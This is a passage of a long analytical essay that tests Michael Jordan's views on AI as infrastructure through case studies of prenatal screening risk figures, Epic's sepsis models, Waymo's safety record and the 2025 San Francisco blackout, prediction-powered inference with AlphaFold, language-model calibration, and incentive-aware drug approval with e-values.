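Since 2011, doctors have been able to screen for Down syndrome by reading fragments of the pregnancy's DNA in the mother's blood. *Modernizing reporting and communication of isolated echogenic intracardiac foci* (Oyelese, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cell-free DNA test detects over 99% of cases, and that a woman with a low-risk result has a remaining risk of less than 1 in 10,000. The paper gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to 3 for foci alone. Even a ratio of 20 would raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 500.

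The blood test makes an old risk figure wrong by lowering the risk before the scan, even if the likelihood ratio stays the same. In Jordan's story, the sharper machine changed the ratio itself. A clinic has to know when and where both the ratio and the pre-scan risk came from.

American guidelines now reflect this. In *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #57*, Prabhu, Kuller and Biggio (2021) call isolated foci a normal variant of no clinical importance in women with a negative screening result. They recommend no further evaluation for these women. If a woman has had no screening, they advise doctors to estimate her risk and discuss it and the blood test with her. The society reaffirmed this advice in 2025.

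Oyelese and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that doctors' reporting of foci had changed little, partly because of fear of lawsuits. They describe a study of another usually harmless marker, small cysts in the brain, in which 82% of the women heard that the finding was probably benign. Weeks later, 62% still believed that it carried some risk. Oyelese and colleagues would leave isolated foci out of the report when a detailed scan and the blood test are both reassuring, but they acknowledge that other clinicians prefer to tell patients everything.

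A better test made the outdated figure mostly harmless, and nobody had to build the provenance system Jordan wants. But that took years, and the test doesn't help women who decline it or can't get it.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Hospitals have since met a similar problem with software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a company that makes electronic health record software, supplies a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their record and alerts staff when the estimate is high.

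Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that Epic's first sepsis model scored from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests. Some of this spread may come from differences in method. The model keeps updating its score during a hospital stay, and using only each patient's highest score measures something different from counting every prediction.

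Epic then released a second version, which hundreds of US hospitals use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement, but performance still varied a lot between institutions. Staff also received many alerts, and only a small share were correct.

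A model with a good AUC can still produce many false alarms, for the same reason that most fetuses with white spots are healthy. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 5% of patients develop sepsis and that a model sends alerts for 80% of them and for 15% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, 40 alerts are correct and about 143 are wrong, so roughly one in five is correct. In a hospital where only 2% develop sepsis, about one alert in ten is correct, although the model is just as good at telling patients apart. Nurses there who learn to ignore the alerts would be responding sensibly to what they see.

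The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers five of Epic's models, including ones that predict whether a patient will deteriorate or miss an appointment. The models' AUCs were lower and more variable in outside tests than in Epic's own figures. These studies can't show whether a model has aged or never suited a given hospital's patients. They also measure accuracy, so they don't show how many patients were harmed.

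Both 2026 studies of accuracy recommend that each hospital test a model on its own patients, and newer versions of several Epic models should let hospitals adapt them to local data. Many hospitals have installed sepsis tools without such a test. Testing is fairly quick for sepsis, because staff learn within days which patients had it, but much slower for a rare condition. In the ultrasound example, only 5 affected fetuses in 10,000 pregnancies have spots, so a clinic might need many years to measure the new likelihood ratio.

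But the clinic could notice within weeks that something had changed. In 1,000 scans, the number with spots would jump from about 10 to about 50, and staff could count them without waiting for any births. If the clinic's software also recorded details of the original study, such as its date, machine and patients, it could flag the mismatch and widen the stated uncertainty. The geneticist had apparently noticed the rise, but nothing connected it to the risk she was quoting.

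In Jordan's story, a statistician who happened to be in the room noticed the error. A general-purpose model could now make the same check for every patient, so more capable AI might be part of the remedy, though the model would still need a record of which machine produced the original data.

Neither the scanner nor the old risk figure involved anything like human intelligence, yet false positives of this kind led to lost pregnancies. This is good evidence for Jordan's claim that such systems can do serious harm and need engineers who track provenance, but it doesn't show how large the risks from more intelligent systems are.

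## Driverless cars and the traffic system around them

In the 2019 version of his essay, Jordan predicted, without giving a date, that a working system of driverless transport would probably look more like air traffic control than like today's inattentive drivers, who each watch the road ahead and barely coordinate. The system would be far more complex than air traffic control because it would use huge amounts of data to make small decisions for every vehicle. He wanted engineers to put the problems of building such a system first and warned that focusing on imitating human skill could distract them.

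In May 2026, Jordan again compared driving with flying. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that planes crashed often when he was a child, and he credited the improvement to autopilots, with a human pilot who steps in when needed. He wanted a similar blend on the roads, and he thought that just "putting a super intelligence behind the wheel of a car" was a dumb way to think about technology.

Flying became safer partly because of autopilots, but also because of reliable jet engines, radar, better crew training and investigators who publish the causes of crashes. Jordan's two comparisons support different projects, because an autopilot flies one aircraft while air traffic control keeps many aircraft apart.

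Splitting control between a person and an autopilot, as planes do, also transfers badly to cars. A pilot at cruising height usually has some time to take over, but a driver may have only a second or two. Many cars on sale can steer and brake themselves, but the driver must stay alert. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this monotonous task wears down drivers' attention, and many of them trust the system too much.

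### A thousand drivers and two roads

A textbook example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, puts numbers on the airport traffic jam in Jordan's 2019 rejoinder.

A thousand drivers can choose between two roads. The old road always takes 60 minutes. The new road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so 6 minutes if 100 drivers use it and 60 if they all do. An app that finds each user the fastest route will always pick the new road, because it is never slower. All thousand drivers take it, and each trip lasts 60 minutes. If they split evenly, 500 of them would need 30 minutes and the other 500 would need 60, an average of 45. (With a share *x* on the new road, the average is 60*x*² + 60(1 − *x*), which is lowest when *x* is one half.)

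Drivers won't keep to the even split by choice, because anyone on the old road can save almost 30 minutes by switching. But that switch slows each of the 500 drivers already on the new road by 3.6 seconds, or 30 minutes in total. The group gains nothing, and each further switch makes it worse off.

A toll can maintain the split. Suppose every driver values an hour at $20 and the toll on the new road is $10, which is worth half an hour to them. Drivers will take the new road only if it saves them at least 30 minutes, which it does until half of them are on it. The toll then cancels out the time saved, so nobody is better off unless the road's operator returns the money. If the operator divides the $5,000 it collects equally among the thousand drivers, each gets $5 and ends up as well off as with a free 45-minute trip.

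An app could also reach 45 minutes without a toll, by assigning drivers to roads at random. A toll does better when some drivers are in more of a hurry than others. Suppose on a given morning half the drivers value an hour at $40 and half at $10. With a $10 toll, the first group takes the new road and the second stays on the old one.

| How the thousand drivers travel | Average trip | Total cost of their time |
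| --- | --- | --- |
| All on the new road | 60 minutes | $25,000 |
| Even split at random | 45 minutes | $18,750 |
| Even split by a $10 toll | 45 minutes | $15,000 |

A company could try to get the information in the last row by predicting who is in a hurry, but Jordan rejects this as intrusive and unreliable. Drivers can instead show how urgent their trip is by paying or refusing the toll, without revealing anything else, though a $5 rebate only partly makes up for differences in income.

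Singapore began charging drivers to enter its crowded center in 1975, London in 2003 and New York in 2025. They did this with human drivers, which supports Jordan's view that better infrastructure doesn't have to wait for human-like machines. The charges are a simple version of what Jordan imagined, since the government sets them and streets don't bid for drivers. Ride-hailing companies raise fares when demand is high, but those fares ration cars rather than road space.

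### The safety record

Driverless services grew by making each car drive well. Alphabet's Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Each car has sensors, detailed maps and driving software, and it shares the road with human drivers under the ordinary traffic rules. Waymo's dispatch system matches cars to riders, but no controller coordinates them with the rest of the traffic. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company was providing more than half a million rides a week by November 2026.

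The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Crash rates are hard to compare because driverless companies have had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard.

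Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a rate 68% lower. Because there were only 64 crashes, the 95% range for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, allowing for chance alone. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

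Waymo's own researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. eWeek reported that this study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries with Waymo's cars. Waymo has since extended the figures to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Over that distance, they had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

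Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes in the same cities, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and, for injuries, adds an allowance for unreported crashes. These choices are reasonable, but they affect the results a lot in some places. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures measure different outcomes, but part of the gap may come from the adjustments. Across all cities, the two sources agree closely on injury crashes, and IIHS found 81% fewer.

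*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. To test whether this was because Waymo's cars are newer than most, the study also compared Waymo with drivers of the latest cars, and Waymo still had 90% fewer claims.

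Another reason for the lower injury rate is that an empty car has no passengers to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes were empty, which explained about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injured someone. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's figure of 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, since an empty car can still hit a pedestrian.

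The age of the data is harder to deal with. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out to Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles describe an older product. Jordan's prenatal scan example has the same provenance problem. Deaths are also too rare for a useful comparison. The US average is roughly one death per 100 million miles, which would imply about three deaths over Waymo's whole record.

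A good driver can prevent some kinds of crashes better than others. Waymo's figures show that its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Other drivers probably cause most of them, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Coordination between vehicles could prevent some of these crashes, but so could replacing more human drivers with Waymos, which wouldn't require a central system.

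### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also hit cellular networks.

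A cautious rule can jam a whole fleet, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every four hours, and each answer takes a minute. That makes 200 requests an hour, and a team of 20 can answer 1,200. If a blackout makes every car need an answer after each 15 minutes of driving, the team can reach each car only once every 40 minutes, so the average car stands still for 25 of those minutes. If the fleet doubles and the team doesn't, the average car stands still for 65 minutes out of every 80.

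*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to state regulators, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the area and disclosed 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. The cars resumed driving on their own in 96% of cases. People had to retrieve them in at least 63 others, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

During the blackout, a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew heading to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. SFMTA acknowledged that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Most of that day's 911 calls had nothing to do with driverless cars.

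This is the best evidence for Jordan's forecast. Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car, and Waymo says the practice worked in smaller outages. It failed when hundreds of cars needed the same few people at once, which no test of a single car would have revealed. The city had an earlier warning during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the same hotline without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo.

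Jordan's idea of a hybrid system also seems more convincing after the blackout, though less comfortable. Waymo's service is already a hybrid, with people working in a support center instead of the driver's seat. Reimer told Sataua that the service is "highly automated" but has many human components behind the scenes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car.

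### Shared mistakes and outside control

Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes. On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. The California Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had paused them in May after similar incidents, made changes, and begun bringing them back in late July. The safety figures above don't show whether the ban was justified, because Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets.

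Better driving software might fix this problem, and so might a reliable public feed of road closures, which is the kind of infrastructure Jordan has in mind. One update to shared software can also correct every car that runs it, which isn't possible with the habits of human drivers. Waymo's recalls, such as the one in December 2025 after some of its cars passed stopped school buses, mostly involve changing code.

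California has given officials some control over whole fleets of driverless cars. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can order the cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. Companies must also answer first responders within 30 seconds. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

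Officials can clear a district of cars, much as an air traffic controller closes a piece of airspace, but only in emergencies. On a normal day the cars still find their own way through traffic. So Jordan's forecast has come true only in small part, and in the opposite order from the one he recommended, because the cars became competent before outside control was added.

Aviation developed in the same order. The US Congress created a federal agency with control over the nation's airspace in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Waiting for a coordinated road system would also have meant more injury crashes. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had 841 more of them than its cars did over the same miles.

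There is less evidence on congestion. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, and that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. If the same holds for a typical trip, a five-mile ride involves almost ten miles of driving. Whether that slows traffic depends on what the ride replaces, since taxis also drive empty and private cars circle for parking. Improving how each car drives doesn't reduce empty miles, but charging for road space would give Waymo a reason to cut them.

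### Is a driverless car an imitation of a driver?

A driverless car is an imitation in the sense that it does a human job on roads built for human eyes, often with software trained on recordings of human drivers. But Waymo needs its cars to arrive without hitting anything, not to think like people. The cars sense their surroundings in all directions at once, measure distance with lasers and never get drunk or tired. Much of their safety advantage probably comes from these differences from human drivers.

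By Jordan's definition, a Waymo is mostly not human-imitative AI. It doesn't fit his picture of infrastructure either, because its builders focused on the individual vehicle. Its success counts against his advice about what to build first, but it does little to support pursuing AGI, since Waymo built a competent specialized driving system rather than a superintelligence.

The line between human-like AI and intelligent infrastructure may blur. In 2024, Waymo's researchers described an experimental driving system built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, hoping that its broad knowledge would help with unusual situations on the road. If such systems handle construction zones and traffic lights that have lost power better than specialized software does, research on human-like AI will have helped fix a transport problem that Jordan expected it to distract from.

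## Using AlphaFold's predictions as evidence

In medicine and transport, Jordan mostly described problems for other engineers to solve, but in science he helped build a solution. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which Jordan wrote with four co-authors, presents a method that lets scientists use a model's predictions as evidence and still report valid error bars. The method is the clearest technical product of his program so far.

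Their main example uses AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Measuring a shape in a laboratory is slow and expensive, so scientists have measured only about 200,000. AlphaFold has predicted over 214 million, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute.

Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that he is a big admirer of AlphaFold, which is very accurate overall. But scientists usually ask about things that few people have studied, and a model's training data contains few examples of those. Its errors on a new question may all be in the same direction, and averaging millions of predictions doesn't remove that bias. Nothing in the output indicates the bias to the scientist.

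*How to use AI for discovery* (2023), a press release about the method, goes too far in saying that AlphaFold provides no notion of confidence in a structure, because AlphaFold gives a confidence score for every position in a protein. Jordan is correct in his narrower complaint that those scores do not provide error bars on the answer to a scientist's question, such as how often two features of proteins occur together.

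### Phosphorylation and disorder

Some stretches of a protein, called intrinsically disordered regions, never settle into a stable shape. Cells modify proteins after making them. In phosphorylation, a cell attaches a phosphate group, which can switch a protein's activity on or off. Biologists suspected that phosphorylation happens more often in disordered regions, which are flexible and easy to reach.

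In 2022, Isabell Bludau and colleagues tested the idea at hundreds of thousands of positions in proteins. They used AlphaFold's structures to predict which positions were disordered and analyzed the predictions as if they were measurements. They expressed the link between phosphorylation and disorder as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a phosphorylated position is disordered divided by the odds for an unphosphorylated one. A ratio of 1 means there is no link.

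Angelopoulos and colleagues used 10,803 of these positions, for which they also had measurements. In each of 100 trials, they kept the measurements for a random sample and hid the rest. They then built 95% confidence intervals from the sample's measurements alone, from the predictions alone and from both together, and compared the intervals with the result from all 10,803 measurements.

The interval for the odds ratio from predictions alone was far too narrow and much too high. Measured data alone gave valid intervals, but these were often so wide that they included 1. The combined method gave valid intervals that were narrower at every sample size the researchers tried. With it, they needed 316 measured positions to show that the odds ratio was above 1, compared with 799 using measured data alone.

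A workshop module, *Proteomics with AlphaFold*, gives the figures for one random split of nearly the same data, with 500 measured positions.

| Evidence | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 measured positions | 2.07 | 1.29 to 3.37 |
| Predictions alone | 2.72 | 2.41 to 3.07 |
| Both combined | 2.27 | 1.64 to 3.15 |
| All 10,802 measured positions | 2.13 | 1.92 to 2.37 |

The interval from the predictions alone is narrow but lies entirely above the best estimate of 2.13, and a researcher who had only the predictions would have no reason to doubt it. The combined interval contains 2.13 and is about as narrow as one from 1,080 measured positions would be. But the method can't make up for very scarce data. In a split with 100 measured positions, the combined interval ran from 0.99 to 3.29, so it didn't quite rule out that there was no link.

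The result from predictions alone also depends on an arbitrary cutoff, which the researcher has to choose because the predictions give each position a probability of disorder. In the module, the odds ratio rises from 2.24 with a cutoff of 0.2 to 2.91 with a cutoff of 0.8. The lowest cutoff happens to give an interval that contains 2.13, but nobody could know that without measurements.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found much the same in astronomy, genetics, ecology and census data. The predictions alone missed the true value every time. In the six problems where they compared sample sizes, the combined method needed between 15% (for gene expression) and 60% (for the protein question) fewer measured cases. Another problem was to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. According to the press release, the models were accurate on individual regions, but the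 estimate for the whole forest was badly skewed, probably because the models handled newer patterns of deforestation poorly.

### How the correction works

For an average or a percentage, the method takes the average prediction over the many cases nobody has measured. It then uses the measured cases to find out how far the predictions run too high or too low, and corrects for that:

estimate = average prediction on the unmeasured cases + average of (measured value − prediction) on the measured cases

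With *N* unmeasured and *n* measured cases, the variance of this estimate is

Var(prediction)/*N* + Var(error)/*n*

where Var is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the total on each side.

Suppose a model labels 40% of a million protein positions as disordered. A laboratory then measures another 1,000 positions, chosen at random. The model wrongly labels 71 of these as disordered and misses 21 that are disordered, so it overestimates the disordered share by 5 percentage points. Subtracting this error gives a corrected estimate of 35%.

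The errors have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the first term of the variance is negligible when *N* is a million. The margin is therefore 1.96 × 0.3/√1,000, or 0.019, and the interval is 35% plus or minus 1.9 points. The laboratory's 1,000 measurements alone would also give 35%, but with a margin of 3.0 points, and it would need about 2,500 measurements to match the combined method. The predictions alone would give 40% plus or minus 0.1 points, which is off by 5 points, fifty times the stated margin.

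The method helps here because the model's errors vary less than the measurements do. If the model flipped a coin for each position, its errors would vary more, and the margin would grow to 4.3 points. The interval would still be valid, but the laboratory would do better to ignore the model. PPI++, a refinement by Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic, avoids most of this loss by giving less weight to poor predictions. With the good model, the best weight is about 0.8, and the margin shrinks from 1.9 to 1.7 points.

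Survey statisticians have used this kind of correction for decades. The 2023 paper extended it to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, and proved that the intervals are valid for any machine-learning model. This fits Jordan's view that engineers can safely use a system they don't understand if they build the right checks around it.

The example supports his claim that AGI talk distracts from useful work less well. Prediction-powered inference needs a good predictor, and AlphaFold came from a laboratory whose founders set out to build AGI. Jordan points out that AlphaFold, unlike a language model, was designed for a particular set of problems. That is true of the program, but the laboratory's much broader ambition helped attract the people and money that produced AlphaFold.

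### Where the measured cases come from

In *How to use AI for discovery*, Jordan said there was "really no limit" to the kinds of question the method could help with. The method does require the measured cases to be a random sample of the population the scientist is asking about, or to differ from it in a way the scientist can correct for. The model also shouldn't have been trained on these cases, because it will usually make smaller errors on cases it has already seen.

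Existing protein structures can fail on both counts. Many come from proteins that crystallize easily, and AlphaFold learned from measured structures. In the worked example, suppose predictions are 5 points too high for proteins that are easy to measure and 15 points too high for the other nine-tenths. The true figure is then 26%. A laboratory that measured only the easy proteins would still report 35% plus or minus 1.9 points, and the formula would not reveal the error.

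Angelopoulos and colleagues didn't face this problem because they used a set of proteins that had already been measured and hid some of the answers at random. That is a fair test of the mathematics, but it is easier than drawing conclusions about 214 million proteins. For that, a biologist would need new measurements on a random sample, including proteins that are hard to measure.

The method can handle two kinds of difference between the measured and unmeasured cases. In the first, the mix of cases changes, but the link between their features and the outcome stays the same. The researchers tested this on census data by making women 80% of the unmeasured group. In the second, some outcomes become more or less common, but cases with a given outcome still look the same. The researchers tested this on images from an automated ocean instrument, using labeled images from 2013 to count the plankton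 in 329,832 images from 2014. The method's interval contained the true count, while predictions alone missed it.

Jordan's prenatal scan example fits neither case. The sharper machine made white spots more common on scans of healthy fetuses, which changed both how healthy fetuses looked and what the spots implied. Reweighting the old study would not fix that without data from the new machine. The 2023 paper left such general changes open.

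### Ranges for single cases, and later extensions

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, puts a range around a single prediction, whereas prediction-powered inference estimates a property of a whole population. Suppose a model has predicted the prices of 999 houses that have since sold, and the 950th smallest of its errors is $40,000. If the next house comes from the same market, a range of $40,000 on either side of its predicted price will contain the real price at least 95% of the time. This works for any model, but the 95% is an average over all houses, so the range might contain the real price far less often for unusual houses. Ron Boger and colleagues, from the Berkeley laboratories of Jordan and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, used conformal prediction to search huge protein collections for useful candidates, such as new gene editors.

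Much of the later work on prediction-powered inference tries to get more out of each measurement. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) has researchers favor measuring protein structures that the model is likely to get wrong, then reweight the results to avoid bias. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) also deals with which measurements to make. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that using predictions for only some cases can beat using them for all. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software to calculate how many measurements a planned study needs.

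Several of these papers use the same AlphaFold question as a test. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025), for example, reports tighter intervals for the same odds ratio. Progress on this dataset is little indication of how well the methods work when the measured cases are not a random sample.

Researchers also use the method to evaluate language models, so a tool from Jordan's program helps the companies he criticizes measure their own products. Human graders are expensive, so developers often have one model grade another's answers, but the grading model has biases. Suppose it passes 80% of 50,000 answers, and people who check a random 500 find that its pass rate is 6 points too high. The method corrects the pass rate to 74% and gives an interval that accounts for the grading model's mistakes. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Angelopoulos,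 Jacob Eisenstein and others on how to split a budget between cheap and expensive graders.

### Do language models have error bars?

Jordan told Schrepel that language models have no error bars and sound equally certain whatever you tell them. In his 2025 paper, he called their apparent handling of uncertainty partly an illusion, because they learned how to express doubt from the people who wrote their training text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that a model stating its confidence is generating more text, and that it has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right.

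Researchers can test this by asking models to state their confidence as a number. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and requested a probability with each answer. Some questions needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. Fifty were practically unanswerable, such as one about the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

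They graded the models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average.

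Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of probabilities and was right more often when it was more confident. Jordan's remark that models sound equally certain therefore doesn't hold for it, at least when someone asks it for a number.

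The near-tie with the volunteer makes the models seem better at judging their own answers than they are, because the Brier score also rewards knowing more answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, which is worse than its actual score, so its confidence did help to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer got only 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by the same method, but actually scored 0.105. This suggests that the volunteer had a much better sense than Gemini of which answers were wrong, though one volunteer is a very small sample.

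Another doubt about the test is that the answer options for the unanswerable questions may have hinted at the correct answers. The better models usually gave 25% confidence on these questions but were right far more than a quarter of the time. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study.

Other work supports Jordan's complaint about overconfidence. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for training language models to be self-consistent, reports that they are often systematically overconfident and that their calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful outputs. But the problem may lie partly in how models report their uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an internal signal of whether an answer is likely to be right, which a model's stated confidence often doesn't match.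 Steering the stated confidence toward that signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. If a model contains such a signal, its talk of uncertainty is not just an imitation of human writing.

So Jordan's claim is too strong as stated. A model can give a useful probability, but without a guarantee, and users rarely see that probability unless they ask for it. Good calibration doesn't stop a model from saying false things. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can score well and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. This matters less in mathematics when a computer can check the model's proof. ConfidenceBench didn't test whether models report lower confidence when their information is old, which is the kind of uncertainty Jordan most wants them to handle.

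Developers could add a guarantee from outside the model, for example with conformal prediction. They would need a set of questions with known answers that resembles what users will ask, which is hard to build for a general-purpose model because users can ask it almost anything.

### Events without measured cases

Many of the dangers that worry researchers such as Bengio are events that have never happened, and these methods are of little use for studying them. Suppose people check 1,000 randomly chosen outputs of a system and find no disastrous ones. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% interval for no events in 1,000 cases. If the system produces a million outputs a day, that could mean as many as 3,000 disasters a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, people would have to check about three million outputs and find no disasters.

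The variance formula doesn't help either if the sample contains no errors, because their measured spread is then zero, and so is the part of the margin that should reflect them. Statisticians have better formulas for rare events, but none can replace the missing cases. Nobody can collect a sample of an event that could happen only once, such as human extinction.

Continuous monitoring causes a different problem, because an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single look at the data. Someone who checks again after every new case will eventually get a misleading result. Jordan recommends e-values, a newer measure of evidence that allows repeated checks.

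AI agents are harder still, because they can change the population they were tested on. Suppose a developer tests a shopping agent on 1,000 purchases and finds that it overpays by 2% on average. Once millions of people use the agent, sellers will rewrite their listings to attract it, and the 2% will no longer apply. Statisticians call this performativity, and *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) cites work on drawing valid conclusions when predictions affect what they predict. To forecast the agent's losses before its release, the developer would need to know roughly how sellers will respond, which is a question for economics as much as statistics. If the agent acts in a way that nobody thought to test, the 1,000 purchases provide no evidence about that behavior.

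## Drug approval and data sales designed around incentives

The shopping agent's losses are hard to forecast because sellers react to it. A related problem arises when the data come from someone with a stake in the result. A drug company, for example, runs the trials that determine whether it may sell its drug.

Jordan adds economics to statistics because of problems like drug approval. A textbook statistician gathers a random sample, he told Machine Learning Street Talk, but a drug regulator gets its data from companies that want to make money and know things the regulator doesn't. Economists call this information asymmetry, and more sampling does not remove it. In High Signal's *AI at Planetary Scale*, Jordan said that when he watches companies tackle real problems with many kinds of users and services, he almost always finds people from statistics, computing and economics involved.

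An airline can't tell which passengers badly need to travel today, so it offers a menu of service and price combinations and lets them choose. Contract theory, a branch of mechanism design, studies how to create such menus when one side has information the other lacks. Jordan and his colleagues have applied this kind of thinking to drug approval and to the sale of personal data.

### One test, two prizes

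*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) starts with a drug trial that costs $10 million. An effective drug passes 80% of the time, and an ineffective one passes 5% of the time by luck. The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator does not.

A company with an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of getting it approved, and the trial costs $10 million. If approval is worth $100 million, the company can expect to earn $5 million, which is $5 million less than the trial costs. It therefore doesn't submit the drug, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect to earn $50 million, or $40 million after paying for the trial, so it submits the drug. If there are 20 such drugs for every effective one, one ineffective drug is approved by chance for every 0.8 effective drugs, and 56% of approved drugs don't work.

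The 5% threshold limits how often an ineffective drug passes, but not the share of approved drugs that are ineffective, because that share depends on who applies. Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) therefore describes ordinary testing as not incentive compatible, meaning that it doesn't discourage a company from testing a drug it knows is a placebo. To do so, the chance of passing by luck must be no higher than the trial's cost divided by the profit from approval. This limit is 10% for the $100 million drug and 1% for the $1 billion drug.

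### Payoffs tied to evidence

A regulator often doesn't know how much a drug will earn, so it can't look up the right threshold. Bates and colleagues solve this with e-values. An e-value is a score calculated from the trial's results. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if the drug doesn't work, so a high score is evidence that the drug works. The score is like the payout on a $1 bet that the drug works, which returns at most $1 on average if the drug is useless.

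The regulator then gives the company a license to earn at most the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value:

largest permitted profit = trial cost × e-value

If a drug is ineffective, the e-value averages at most 1, so the company can't expect to earn back more than it spent. Bates and colleagues also showed that only this kind of contract deters companies with ineffective drugs, because any payoff rule that does so is an e-value multiplied by the cost.

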